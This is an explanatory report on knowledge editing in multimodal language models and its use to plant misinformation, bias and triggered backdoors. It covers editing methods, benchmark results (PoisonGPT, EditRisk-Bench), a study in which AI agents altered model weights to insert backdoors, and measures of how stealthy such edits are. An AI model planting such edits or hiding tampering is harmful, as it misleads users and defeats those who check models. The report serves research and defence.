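# Knowledge editing as an attack on multimodal language models, and what makes such an edit hard to notice

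## What is knowledge editing, and what does it change in a model that reads images?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing one fact or response in a trained AI model while trying to leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. Researchers first developed it for text-only language models, and since 2023 they have also tried it on multimodal language models, which take images (and sometimes other media) as input along with text. They intended it as a way to correct outdated or mistaken answers without retraining the model from scratch. But the method doesn't require the new answer to be true, so someone can also use it to plant a falsehood in a model that otherwise seems normal.

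For example, a model shown a photo of the Sagrada Família, the basilica in Barcelona, might answer "Madrid" when asked which city the building is in. A knowledge edit should change that answer to "Barcelona".

### From a photo to an answer

*M2Edit* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical multimodal language model into a visual encoder, a part that converts visual information for the language model, and the language model itself. Researchers call the middle part a projector, alignment module or multimodal interface, among other names. This report calls it the "connector".

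The photo of the basilica goes first to the visual encoder, which turns it into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent what the picture shows. The language model can't use these vectors directly because it was trained on words, so the connector translates them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Different models use different connectors. BLIP-2, which appears in many studies of multimodal editing, uses a small transformer called the Q-Former. MiniGPT-4 adds one layer after the same Q-Former, and LLaVA uses a small, ordinary neural network.

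Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, write what reaches the language model as a single sequence. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$H = [\,P(E(i)),\ \mathrm{Embed}(x)\,]$$

where $i$ is the image, $x$ the question, $E$ the visual encoder and $P$ the connector. The translated photo comes first and the words of the question follow. The language model runs this sequence through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It outputs one token, adds it to the sequence, and carries on until the answer is complete. By this stage the photo is just more input, in the same format as the words.

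The model may have answered "Madrid" because the connector dropped a detail that distinguishes this basilica, because the model mistook it for another building, or because it recognised the building but has the wrong city stored for it. An editor who looks only at the answer can't tell which of these happened. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts these models' errors in roughly this way, and *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares the visual kind to colour blindness in a person.

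### Why edit at all?

The facts a model has learned can go out of date. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a model shown a photo of Lionel Messi and asked which club he plays for gives the stale answer, Paris Saint-Germain, instead of the newer one, Inter Miami. Cheng and colleagues and *MME-Survey* (2024), a survey of how researchers evaluate multimodal models, both give the cost of retraining as the reason to edit a model instead. Training the existing model a little further on a few new facts is cheaper, but Cheng and colleagues warn that the model may then overfit to those facts and forget others. They credit Anton Sinitsin and colleagues with proposing model editing in 2020 to avoid this problem.

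What everyone wants from an edit fits in one line. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets), and let the edit consist of an image $i_e$, a question $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e$. Adapting the definition by Pan and colleagues, the model after the edit should behave like this:

$$f_{\text{post}}(i,x)=\begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } (i,x)\in \mathcal N(i_e,x_e)\\ f_\theta(i,x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

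Here $\mathcal N(i_e,x_e)$ is the neighbourhood of the edit, meaning all the inputs that ask for the same thing in other words or with another picture. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which inputs belong to $\mathcal N$. It clearly includes a second photo of the basilica and excludes a photo of a bowl of fruit. But the definition doesn't cover questions like "Which river is nearest to this building?" The model's answer to that should change once it has the right city, but not to "Barcelona".

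### The families of editing methods

Constrained fine-tuning is the simplest method. The editor trains the model on the new answer in the usual way but restricts which weights can change. In the multimodal studies, researchers train only the connector or a single layer of the language model and freeze the rest. Cheng and colleagues found that, on visual questions, every dedicated editing method they tried was better than fine-tuning at getting the model to give the new answer. But Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who used harder edits in *MMKE-Bench*, found that fine-tuning the language model worked about as well as most of the other methods.

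Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the model stores a fact. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which was built for text models. Zhou and colleagues describe its search as three runs of the model. In the first, the model answers a question normally. In the second, the editor garbles the input until the answer is wrong. In the third, the editor keeps the input garbled but restores one internal state to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that state is probably closely tied to the fact. ROME then computes a small change to the weights of one layer, using an algebraic formula rather than further training.

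Zhou and colleagues used ROME to edit the language model inside BLIP-2. For facts about what a picture shows, the edited model gave the new answer 80.4% of the time on the photo used for the edit, but only 58.8% of the time on other photos of the same thing. Their own method, which edits a layer in each of the three parts, reached 93.2% and 76.2%. They take this as evidence that an edit to one part alone carries over poorly to new images. That seems fair, though the two methods also differ in how they choose their layers.

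Learned editors use a separate network to compute the edit. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses a set of small auxiliary networks, which must first be trained on example edits. They take the gradient for the new answer, which is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push the weights, and turn it into a different weight change that should produce the new answer while disturbing the model less. MEND splits the gradient into compact factors to keep the computation manageable, and each edit is quick once the networks are trained. Knowledge Editor (KE), an older method, also changes the model's weights but predicts the change with a different kind of network.

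SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and stores the edits in an external memory. A small classifier predicts whether each question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second small model (the "counterfactual model") answers using the question and the closest stored edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. In the version that Li and colleagues ran, the classifier was BERT and the counterfactual model was a small version of OPT, both text models. Such a classifier seems unable to distinguish "Which city is this building in?" with a photo of the basilica from the same question with a photo of a different building.

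In-context editing (IKE is the usual example) changes only the model's input, not its weights. The editor puts the new fact before the user's question, together with worked demonstrations that a search step picks for their similarity to that fact. Du and colleagues list three types of demonstration: copy, update and retain. The first two show the model how to repeat and apply a new fact, and the third shows it when to leave an answer unchanged. The edit lasts only as long as someone keeps adding this text to the input.

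Fine-tuning, ROME and MEND change the model's weights, so anyone who copies the model file also gets the edit. A SERAC or IKE edit carries over only if SERAC's memory or IKE's added text is copied too.

The success of an edit also depends on which of the three parts an editor changes. BLIP-2 gave the new answer 99.4% of the time when Cheng and colleagues applied MEND to its language model, but 65.2% of the time when they applied it to what they call the vision module. That module was the Q-Former, so in this report's terms they edited the connector, not the visual encoder. They guess that a change near the end of the language model affects the output directly, while a change to the connector only alters what the language model receives.

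Li and colleagues point to another difficulty for editing methods that come from text models. Image vectors tend to be much larger than the signals inside the language model. In Qwen3-VL, the connector's output had an average size of 51.5, compared with 10 to 25.5 in the language-model layers they sampled. Some editing methods use such signals to estimate which changes are safe to make. If a method pools image and text signals, the images dominate that estimate.

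### How researchers score an edit

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer on the edited input itself. With $\theta_e$ for the weights after the edit,

$$\text{Reliability}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{f(i_e,x_e;\theta_e)=y_e\}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over all edits in the test, so reliability is just the share of edits that took. (For SERAC and IKE, read $\theta_e$ as the original model plus its memory or added text.)

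Generality is how often the new answer appears on rewordings of the question or on other images of the same thing. A multimodal model needs both versions. Let $x_r$ be a reworded question and $i_r$ another image:

$$\text{Text generality}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{f(i_e,x_r;\theta_e)=y_e\}\big]$$

$$\text{Image generality}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{f(i_r,x_e;\theta_e)=y_e\}\big]$$

These are the formulas of Pan and colleagues in slightly different notation. A year earlier, Cheng and colleagues printed formulas that use the edited model's own answer to the original question in place of $y_e$. Read literally, those formulas would give a perfect score to a model that kept answering "Madrid" to everything. But in their results table, Cheng and colleagues report a text generality of zero for unedited models on visual questions, so they evidently scored against the intended answer.

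Locality is how far the model's answers on unrelated inputs stay as they were. It also comes in two versions, one for a text question $x$ with no image and one for an unrelated image $i$ with a question about it:

$$\text{Text locality}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{f(x;\theta_e)=f(x;\theta)\}\big]$$

$$\text{Image locality}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{f(i,x;\theta_e)=f(i,x;\theta)\}\big]$$

Neither formula includes the correct answer, so a model that named the wrong author for *Don Quixote* before the edit should keep naming that same wrong author afterward. Text locality and image locality can also differ greatly, because a text question never passes through the encoder or the connector. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2's connector, text locality stayed at 100% while image locality dropped to 8.5%.

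For the basilica, a minimal test could look like this:

| Image | Question | Answer wanted | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photo | Which city is this building in? | Barcelona | Reliability |
| The original photo | Where would a tourist have to go to see this church? | Barcelona | Text generality |
| A night-time photo of the basilica | Which city is this building in? | Barcelona | Image generality |
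| None | Who wrote *Don Quixote*? | The same as before the edit | Text locality |
| A photo of the Prado museum | Which city is this building in? | The same as before the edit | Image locality |

The Prado is a deliberately hard test because it really is in Madrid. An edit that changed the model's answer from "Madrid" to "Barcelona" for any grand Spanish building would fail this test, but could still pass one that used a photo of a bowl of fruit. How informative a locality score is therefore depends on which unrelated questions the test includes.

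It also depends on what counts as "the same". The formulas above are about matching answers, and Pan and colleagues, Du and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues all define locality that way. Li and colleagues compare the whole distribution of probabilities over the next token. They score each unrelated input as

$$\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{after}}\,\|\,p_{\text{before}})\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Identical distributions score 1, and the score sinks towards 0 as they separate.

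Matching and the divergence score can disagree in either direction. Suppose that before the edit the model gave "Madrid" a probability of 0.9 and "Barcelona" 0.1 as the location of the Prado, and that afterwards the split is 0.6 to 0.4. The top answer hasn't changed, so matching gives a perfect 1, while the divergence score is about 0.73. Now suppose the split was 0.51 to 0.49 and flips to 0.49 to 0.51. Matching gives 0 and the divergence score is above 0.99. The first case matters more for checking whether an edit left traces, because matching misses the trace entirely. The version used by Li and colleagues can also miss changes. They study long series of edits and compare the model after each edit with its state just before that edit, not with the original, so a slow drift over a hundred edits could score well at every step.

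Reliability measures whether an edited model gives the new answer, but the results depend on how answers are scored. Cheng and colleagues report both exact matches and the share of correct tokens. For MiniGPT-4 with one fine-tuned layer, the same edits had a reliability on visual questions of 0.1% by exact match and 70.1% by correct tokens, so a reliability figure is close to useless without its scoring rule.

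### MMEdit and MMKE-Bench

Research on multimodal editing starts with a 2023 paper by Cheng and colleagues, who believed they were the first to try it. Their benchmark, MMEdit, has one task for correcting answers to questions about images (6,346 training and 2,093 test examples) and another for correcting image captions (2,849 and 1,000). The examples come from two standard datasets, VQAv2 and COCO Caption, and are cases that a model had handled badly. Locality has its own test sets, with 4,289 text questions from a trivia collection and 5,046 image questions from a general visual one.

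For generality, the researchers needed rewordings and alternative pictures, most of which they made with other AI models. ChatGLM, a language model, rephrased the visual questions. For captions, the researchers wrote 20 prompt templates by hand. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew new pictures from the captions of the old ones. *MME-Survey* objects that synthetic images may not reflect how a model performs in real situations. For example, if the basilica's caption were "a tall stone church with cranes around it", the generator could draw a different church, and "Barcelona" would then be the wrong answer. The method is safer for questions like "How many people are there?" than for questions about a specific named thing.

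By 2025 the early tests were getting too easy. Du and colleagues note that plain fine-tuning of LLaVA reached 99.6% reliability and 95.5% image generality on VLKEB, a successor to MMEdit. Their own MMKE-Bench contains 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images in 33 broad categories. It covers three types of edit:

- visual entity edits, which change facts about a recognisable thing or person (1,591 pieces)
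- visual semantic edits, which change what a gesture, sign or action means, such as a referee's signal for offside (507 pieces)
- user-specific edits, which add personal information, such as facts about somebody's pet (842 pieces)

The knowledge is written as free-flowing descriptions, whereas older benchmarks mostly used triplets like "Sagrada Família, city, Barcelona". Du and colleagues drop text generality, because rewording a whole description makes little sense. They keep portability, which VLKEB introduced to measure whether the model can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning. In their example, one edits who designed the Eiffel Tower and then asks for that person's birth year. For the Sagrada Família, one could ask which language besides Spanish is official in its city, and a model that has only learned to output "Barcelona" will not answer "Catalan".

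Scores on MMKE-Bench are much lower. On LLaVA-1.5, the strongest of the three models in the study, the best method (IKE) averaged 61.5% reliability on image questions and 33.4% portability. SERAC had nearly perfect locality on the same model, at 99.9% for text and 99.7% for images, but its reliability on text questions was 35.65%. Fine-tuning the connector, which can't affect text questions, gave 35.68%, so SERAC's figure must be about what the unedited model scores. SERAC's high locality is therefore unsurprising, since it was barely editing and an unedited model has perfect locality.

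The models in all these tests are small and old. Cheng and colleagues stayed below 10 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger models. Du and colleagues used BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023. In 2026, Li and colleagues still ran their main comparisons on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, with newer models only as a side check. It is not known whether the figures would hold for the much larger multimodal models that most people now use.

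In the visual entity and visual semantic parts of MMKE-Bench, the "new knowledge" is deliberately false. Du and colleagues swap in a picture of a different person or gesture and invent new facts to go with it. Zhou and colleagues also use false answers in their dataset. For example, the editor must make the model answer "koala" for a picture of a capybara. False answers are useful for testing because the model can't already know them, so if one appears, the edit must have put it there. But this means a good part of the published evidence on how well multimodal editing works comes from testing how well it can insert false information.

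## When does a knowledge edit become an attack?

The researchers who edited a model to call a capybara a koala weren't attacking anyone, because they told their readers what they had changed and nobody relied on the result. If someone used the same method to make the same edit, then gave the model to a school without disclosing the change, most people would call it an attack.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, gave that second use the name "editing attack". They write a factual edit as

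$$e=(s,r,o,o^*)$$

where $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation, $o$ the old answer and $o^*$ the new one. "Sagrada Família, city, Madrid, Barcelona" is a correction. One of their own examples, "vaccines, contain, antigens, microchips", is misinformation. The editing method takes the same four items either way, and no step in it checks whether $o^*$ is true.

### What separates the two

| | Ordinary edit | Attack | Can you tell from the model? |
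|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Usually a correction | Usually false, biased or unsafe | Only if you ask the right question and know the answer |
| Purpose | To fix or update | To mislead or do harm | No |
| Consent | The people who run the model agreed | They didn't | No |
| Disclosure | The editor lists the change | The editor hides it | No, though comparing weights with the original can expose a change |
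| Checking | Somebody besides the editor tests it | Only the attacker tests it | No |

Content is the only row that shows up in the model's answers, and even a false answer is weak evidence of an attack. Before any editing, Llama3-8b answered 10% of Chen and colleagues' reworded commonsense questions with the falsehood they wanted to plant, and Alpaca-7b gave the stereotyped answer to 76% of their questions about gender. Someone who catches a model in a mistake will probably blame the model's quality. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper written to argue that editing is a serious safety risk, calls this a security blind spot.

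An edit with true content isn't necessarily benign either. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark for malicious editing, and took 1,868 of its misinformation items from a dataset they describe as capturing real changes in the world over time. They count these items as misinformation because outdated knowledge can also mislead, but the same items could equally well test honest updating.

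A model's weights don't show why an edit was made, or whether anyone consented to it or checked it. Chen and colleagues compared Llama3-8b after malicious edits with the same model after edits that corrected real errors, and saw no noticeable gap on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Youssef and colleagues cite later work in which classifiers did separate malicious edits from benign ones, but those classifiers were presumably detecting the edits' subject matter. They would not distinguish a false claim about vaccines planted by a propagandist from the same claim planted by a safety researcher.

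An edit counts as an attack here when it introduces a false or harmful change without the knowledge of the model's users. By that definition, a company that secretly edited a falsehood into its product would be attacking its customers, even though it owned the weights.

### How an attacker reaches users

To edit a model, an attacker needs its weights, which the developer of an open-weight model publishes for anyone to download. The attacker also needs a computer that can load the model, an editing program, and an account on a hub such as Hugging Face, where people share models. Youssef and colleagues point out that free software libraries already package the main editing methods with worked examples. The attacker doesn't need the original training data or any access to the developer's systems.

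Getting anyone to use the altered copy is probably harder. An attacker can give it a name close to the original's or make it better at something. In a scenario from Youssef and colleagues, an attacker publishes a model fine-tuned to summarise news articles. The model may summarise well, but it also contains edits that push a political view. The hub doesn't verify that the advertised training accounts for everything that changed.

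The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders can only send in text or images and get an answer back. They can't use ROME or MEND, because both need direct access to the model's internals. However, Youssef and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a closed model against tampering by staff who can reach the weights. The same is true of an intruder who gains that access.

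Outsiders can still change what a hosted model receives. An attacker who controls an app that builds prompts and sends them to the model can add a false statement to each one, as in in-context editing. The false statement reaches only the app's users, and only while the attacker controls the app. It's debatable whether this counts as editing, since security researchers already call it prompt injection. But the studies below count it as editing, so their success rates mix attacks on a model with attacks on its input.

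Youssef and colleagues also rank groups by how vulnerable they are. They consider organisations that build or fine-tune models hard to fool, because these organisations have technical skill and use sources they trust. People who download a specialised model for their work are easier targets. In their view, the most vulnerable are people who read AI-written text without knowing where it came from, such as the audience of a journalist who used an edited model. The ranking is their own judgment, and they didn't measure how vulnerable each group is.

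### PoisonGPT

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open text model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. The two researchers then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing.

They claimed that a hub couldn't catch such a model by testing it. As evidence, they ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. That is weak evidence, because nobody would expect a false belief about the moon landing to affect a toxicity test. They also wrote that the model stayed accurate on every prompt except the target one, but the only evidence they gave was one correct answer to another question. A proper locality test would have included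 questions about other astronauts and other "firsts".

Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a product. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, and their post invited readers to join the waiting list. But they were frank about the limits of the impersonation, the weaker half of the attack. It depended on users mistyping EleutherAI's name, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real page.

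PoisonGPT seems to have done almost no practical harm. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its rules on deceptive content. Huynh told the magazine he was "pretty sure" the downloaders knew what it was. The model's page had warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it didn't mention the planted falsehood, which a user would need to know about. PoisonGPT showed that two people could make the edit and publish it on a major hub, but one fact in one model is little evidence of how reliably such edits work.

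### Success rates on text models

Chen and colleagues supplied the missing numbers in a study first posted in 2024 and published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The study covers five text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three editing methods: ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and a simple form of in-context editing without worked demonstrations.

For the misinformation, they used jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) to make a language model write false claims, then had people and other models, including GPT-4, verify them. Some of the claims are about everyday matters, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others, which they call "long-tail", use rare technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, such as "osteoblasts impede myelination". The table gives the percentage of direct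 questions on which the edited model produced the planted answer, which the previous section called reliability.

| Model | ROME: everyday / long-tail | One-layer fine-tuning: everyday / long-tail | In-context: everyday / long-tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 | 76 / 60 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 | 95 / 88 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 | 94 / 96 |
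| Vicuna-7b | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 | 97 / 99 |

The unedited models gave these answers at most 5% of the time on the everyday claims, so the edits caused nearly all of the success on those claims.

Chen and colleagues name two weak combinations of method and model, fine-tuning on Mistral-v0.2 and ROME on Alpaca, where most scores fall below 50%. Their results include a third, fine-tuning on Mistral-v0.1, which scored below 50% on all six measures and only 15% on reworded everyday questions. These failures are less reassuring for a defender than they seem, because an attacker who has picked a model can try every method on it and publish only the version that worked. With the better of the two weight-changing methods for each model, the success rate on everyday claims is never below 73%.

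They also conclude that long-tail falsehoods are harder to plant. On direct questions this is only a tendency, since the long-tail score is higher in six of the fifteen pairs. The gap is much clearer on portability, which here means asking about the same thing under another name ("immunizations" for "vaccines"). The long-tail portability score is lower in all fifteen pairs, and for ROME on Llama3-8b it falls from 72% to 29%. So the model can usually repeat an obscure falsehood, but it often fails to apply it when the question uses a synonym.

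In the half of the study on prejudice, Chen and colleagues planted stereotyped sentences, such as one saying that the poor performer in math is female. They then described a girl and a boy in a math class and asked the models for the gender of the poor performer. After a ROME edit, the five models gave the stereotyped answer between 88% and 96% of the time. Alpaca-7b had already given it 76% of the time before the edit, so its rate rose by only 20 points. Fine-tuning again had little effect on Mistral-v0.2, raising the rate from 20% to 28%.

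Chen and colleagues found that one such sentence can affect unrelated answers, which they call "catastrophic" for fairness. They planted stereotyped sentences in Llama3-8b one at a time, five for each kind of bias (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability), and tested the model on BBQ, a standard set of questions in which the right answer is often that there isn't enough information. After a single gender edit with ROME, the model gave more biased answers about gender, and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, while in-context editing had a much smaller one.

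The scoring treats an answer as unbiased if it is "unknown" or something similar, and as biased if it names a person or group. The edit replaces "unknown" with "female", so it may have taught the model to stop saying "unknown" in general, rather than to hold more prejudices. That would still be bad for users, because the model would be guessing about people where it used to decline. The bias score alone doesn't distinguish between these two faults.

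### EditRisk-Bench

By 2026 the open question was how a planted fact affects a model's reasoning. After the PoisonGPT edit, for example, a model that reasons from the falsehood should answer "Soviet" when asked the nationality of the first person on the moon. Mao and colleagues built EditRisk-Bench mainly around questions of this kind. They assume an attacker who can edit a text model or its context but can't retrain it or see its training data, and who wants unrelated answers to stay normal.

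The benchmark merges older datasets into 6,863 items. Most of them (5,936) deal with misinformation, and 4,868 of those need two or more steps of reasoning. Another 800 test edits that lead to unsafe answers, and 127 deal with bias.

The next table gives their misinformation results on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as ranges in percent. KN (Knowledge Neurons) is an early locate-then-edit method, and MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once.

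| Method | Edit success | Locality | Right final answer on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 21–24 | 95–96 | 16–19 |
| ROME | 87–99 | 41–50 | 18–24 |
| MEMIT | 72–99 | 37–44 | 16–22 |
| IKE | 60–87 | 55–66 | 30–46 |
| WISE | 99–100 | 100 | 26–48 |

The unedited models scored 21–24% on edit success, far above the 5% or less on Chen and colleagues' everyday questions, perhaps because Mao and colleagues gave credit for partly matching answers. Either way, KN achieved nothing, and its high locality means as little as SERAC's did in the last section.

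ROME and MEMIT usually planted the falsehood, but they kept only 37–50% of the unrelated answers intact. The abstract nonetheless describes malicious edits as "largely preserving general capabilities", based on separate general tests where scores hardly moved. The changes to unrelated answers, measured as locality, make the edits harder for an attacker to hide.

Mao and colleagues also report that in-context methods consistently beat methods that change weights. Their numbers don't quite support this, because IKE had lower edit success than ROME on all three models. The claim depends on WISE, which Youssef and colleagues class as a memory-based method, one that stores new facts in a cache that the model reads from. If they are right, an attacker couldn't make a WISE edit just by tampering with prompts.

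The benchmark's most useful result comes from its multi-step questions. ROME planted the individual facts in Llama3-8B 100% of the time, but the model reached the right final answer on 21% of the questions that depended on them. An attacker's false fact therefore often disappears when somebody asks about its consequences, and a user may find that the edited model contradicts itself.

On hosted models, Mao and colleagues could only use in-context methods. (They list DeepSeek-R1 as closed, along with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, although DeepSeek has published its weights.) With IKE, GPT-4 repeated the planted facts 93% of the time but answered only 29% of the multi-step questions in line with them. PokeMQA, a method designed for such questions, raised that to 69%. They conclude that stronger models can be more vulnerable. That may be true, but a model that follows its context more closely, as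 it was designed to, will also score higher on this test, and all three models are now old.

Edits work less reliably as an attacker makes more of them. On DeepSeek-R1, accuracy with PokeMQA fell from 70% with one edited item to 46% with all 3,000, and with IKE it fell from 29% to 12%. Mao and colleagues also found that models answered multi-step questions more accurately when the edits reflected real changes in the world than when they introduced invented facts. With ROME on Llama3-8B, accuracy was 46% for real changes and 21% for invented facts. They think plausible falsehoods are easier for a model to absorb. They may be right, but about three quarters of the real-change questions need only two steps, compared with 38% of the invented ones, so the real-change questions may have been easier.

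### Why not just fine-tune?

Youssef and colleagues make the broadest case that editing deserves its own place on a list of threats. They have four arguments:

- Editing methods suit attackers because they are free, cheap to run, effective and hard to notice.
- Researchers have already used them on text models to plant backdoors, bias and misinformation, and to break safety training.
- Model hubs let people re-publish altered models without checking them.
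- The public and most regulators aren't paying attention to the problem.

They report that MEND can edit ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter model in under 7 seconds once its auxiliary networks are trained, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. As an example of misuse, they describe work by Rima Hazra and colleagues, who used ROME to plant a single unethical response and found that the model then gave unethical answers on other topics. In another study, by Tianjie Ju and colleagues, edited models passed false claims on to unedited ones in conversation.

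Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that editing tends to wreck the model. They concede that some single ROME edits make the model collapse, but say later versions of the method avoid this. The second is that most people use closed models. They reply that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often run open models, whose output then reaches other people. The third is that unedited models already produce bias and falsehoods, so editing adds nothing new. They reply that many detection tools look for systematic patterns, which a single planted fact may not produce.

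Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them, and people were fine-tuning models maliciously before anyone spoke of editing attacks. This strengthens the last objection as far as access is concerned. Both attacks need the same weights and the same route to users, so a defence that denied attackers the access they need for one would also prevent the other.

Youssef and colleagues would say that editing takes far less effort, since by their count ROME needs one example to change a fact, while the fine-tuning methods they compare need hundreds or more. But the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this overstates the difference. They changed single facts by fine-tuning one layer, which beat ROME on Alpaca-7b by 78% to 45% for everyday claims. On Llama3-8b the two methods scored about the same on direct questions (88% and 90%), and fine-tuning carried over better to synonyms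 (86% against 72%). It failed only on the Mistral models. Fine-tuning was also competitive in the multimodal tests of Du and colleagues.

The remaining reason to prefer editing, and the main one for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, is its promise of fewer side effects. That advantage is far from settled, since ROME's locality is only 41–50% in EditRisk-Bench. So editing doesn't seem to let attackers do anything they couldn't already do. But it does make one narrow kind of tampering quick and cheap, with ready-made tools, which probably matters most for people who couldn't have managed a fine-tuning run.

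### Attacks on models that read images

The success rates so far in this section come from text models. One recent demonstration on multimodal models used direct weight editing to plant a backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2) alter the weights of five open models without any training. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and two answer questions about text in images. The altered models were supposed to behave normally until an image contained a pattern too faint for people to see. A screening model would then rate the image as safe, and a text-reading model would output a string chosen by the attacker.

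The screening models gave the wrong verdict on 93–100% of the images that carried the pattern. The text-reading models produced the exact string on 78–100%, and the failures at the low end were garbled versions of the same string. Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. Each completed run cost less than $30 in agent fees and changed at most 0.023% of the weights. The agent's safety filter stopped one of the eight runs.

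In the usual threat model, an attacker downloads an open model, alters it and publishes it again, perhaps under a misspelled name. Dabholkar and colleagues add the case of an insider who tampers with a model already in use. A content filter's operator writes the text instructions, but strangers supply the images, so whoever planted the backdoor can trigger it from outside with an image, without changing the prompt. The study also weakens the argument that such attacks take expertise, because the agents worked out the changes themselves. But it doesn't show that anyone can plant a false fact that ordinary users would encounter.

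An older study, *Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack inspired by editing methods, but it is also a backdoor because it adds a component to the model and needs a trigger. The researchers added a small lookup table to several image models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and BLIP, which writes captions. When an image carried a marked patch, BLIP described a cat on a couch, whatever the picture showed. Its caption scores on clean images didn't change. The researchers also used the table to improve the models on hand-drawn sketches, raising one image classifier's accuracy from 41.7% to 50.3%. An attacker could truthfully advertise that gain, much like the news summariser in the scenario above.

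Researchers who edit multimodal models for benign reasons have started to mention the danger of misuse. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), which studies models that produce both text and images, gives altering historical facts as an example. It also raises the possibility that a model's text and images could contradict each other.

Searches have so far found no study that plants an untriggered falsehood in a multimodal model as an attack, though one may exist. The nearest evidence is the benign work from the previous section, which used deliberately false answers. Zhou and colleagues' ROME edits to BLIP-2 worked much less often on new photos than on the photos used for the edits. That would be a serious problem for an attacker who wanted a model to misidentify a building for everyone, because users supply their own photos.

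## What does "stealthy" mean, and how is it measured?

An attacker who edits a model to say that a building is in the wrong city also needs the edit to go unnoticed. Researchers call this stealthiness and claim it in most attack studies, but they use the word for at least five different properties, and an edit can have one without the others.

### Five meanings of one word

Chen and colleagues call an edit stealthy if the model still scores about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Youssef and colleagues also require the edit to leave irrelevant knowledge unchanged, which is what locality measures. An edit can therefore be stealthy under the first definition but not the second. In EditRisk-Bench, for example, ROME's edits barely changed Llama3-8B's general scores, but only 42% of the unrelated answers in the locality test stayed the same.

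People who study backdoors want the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual pair of measures:

$$\text{Attack success rate}=\frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

$$\text{Clean accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct answers on inputs without the trigger}}{\text{all inputs without the trigger}}$$

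A backdoor counts as stealthy if clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, stays high. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a simple example, a small text model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The poisoned version does the same, with a clean accuracy of about 0.88, but when a prompt begins with a certain short phrase, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. A tester would have to guess the phrase to find this out.

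Clean accuracy is a looser standard than locality because it counts correct answers without tracking which questions they belong to. Two models can both score 0.88 and still disagree on 24% of the test, if each misses 12% of the questions and no question is missed by both.

In attacks on images, the thing to hide is usually the input. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on models that combine vision and language, define stealthiness as concealing malicious information in the input from people and from defences. For slight alterations this has a neat mathematical form. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an image, the requirement is

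$$\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

where the bars measure the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a limit small enough that people don't see it. Other attacks leave visible traces, such as words printed in the picture. For these, Dai and colleagues say the aim is to look natural, which is hard to put a number on.

This definition can't measure the stealth of a planted falsehood that has no trigger. Users supply their own ordinary photos, so $\delta$ is zero and every such edit gets a perfect score, even one that badly damages the model. *FreqDoor* (2026), a backdoor study on vision-language models, avoids this problem by requiring both that the altered image look like the clean one and that the model behave normally on clean images.

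Under the remaining definition, an attack is stealthy if it leaves little unusual in the model's weights or in the "features", the internal signals that the model computes from an input.

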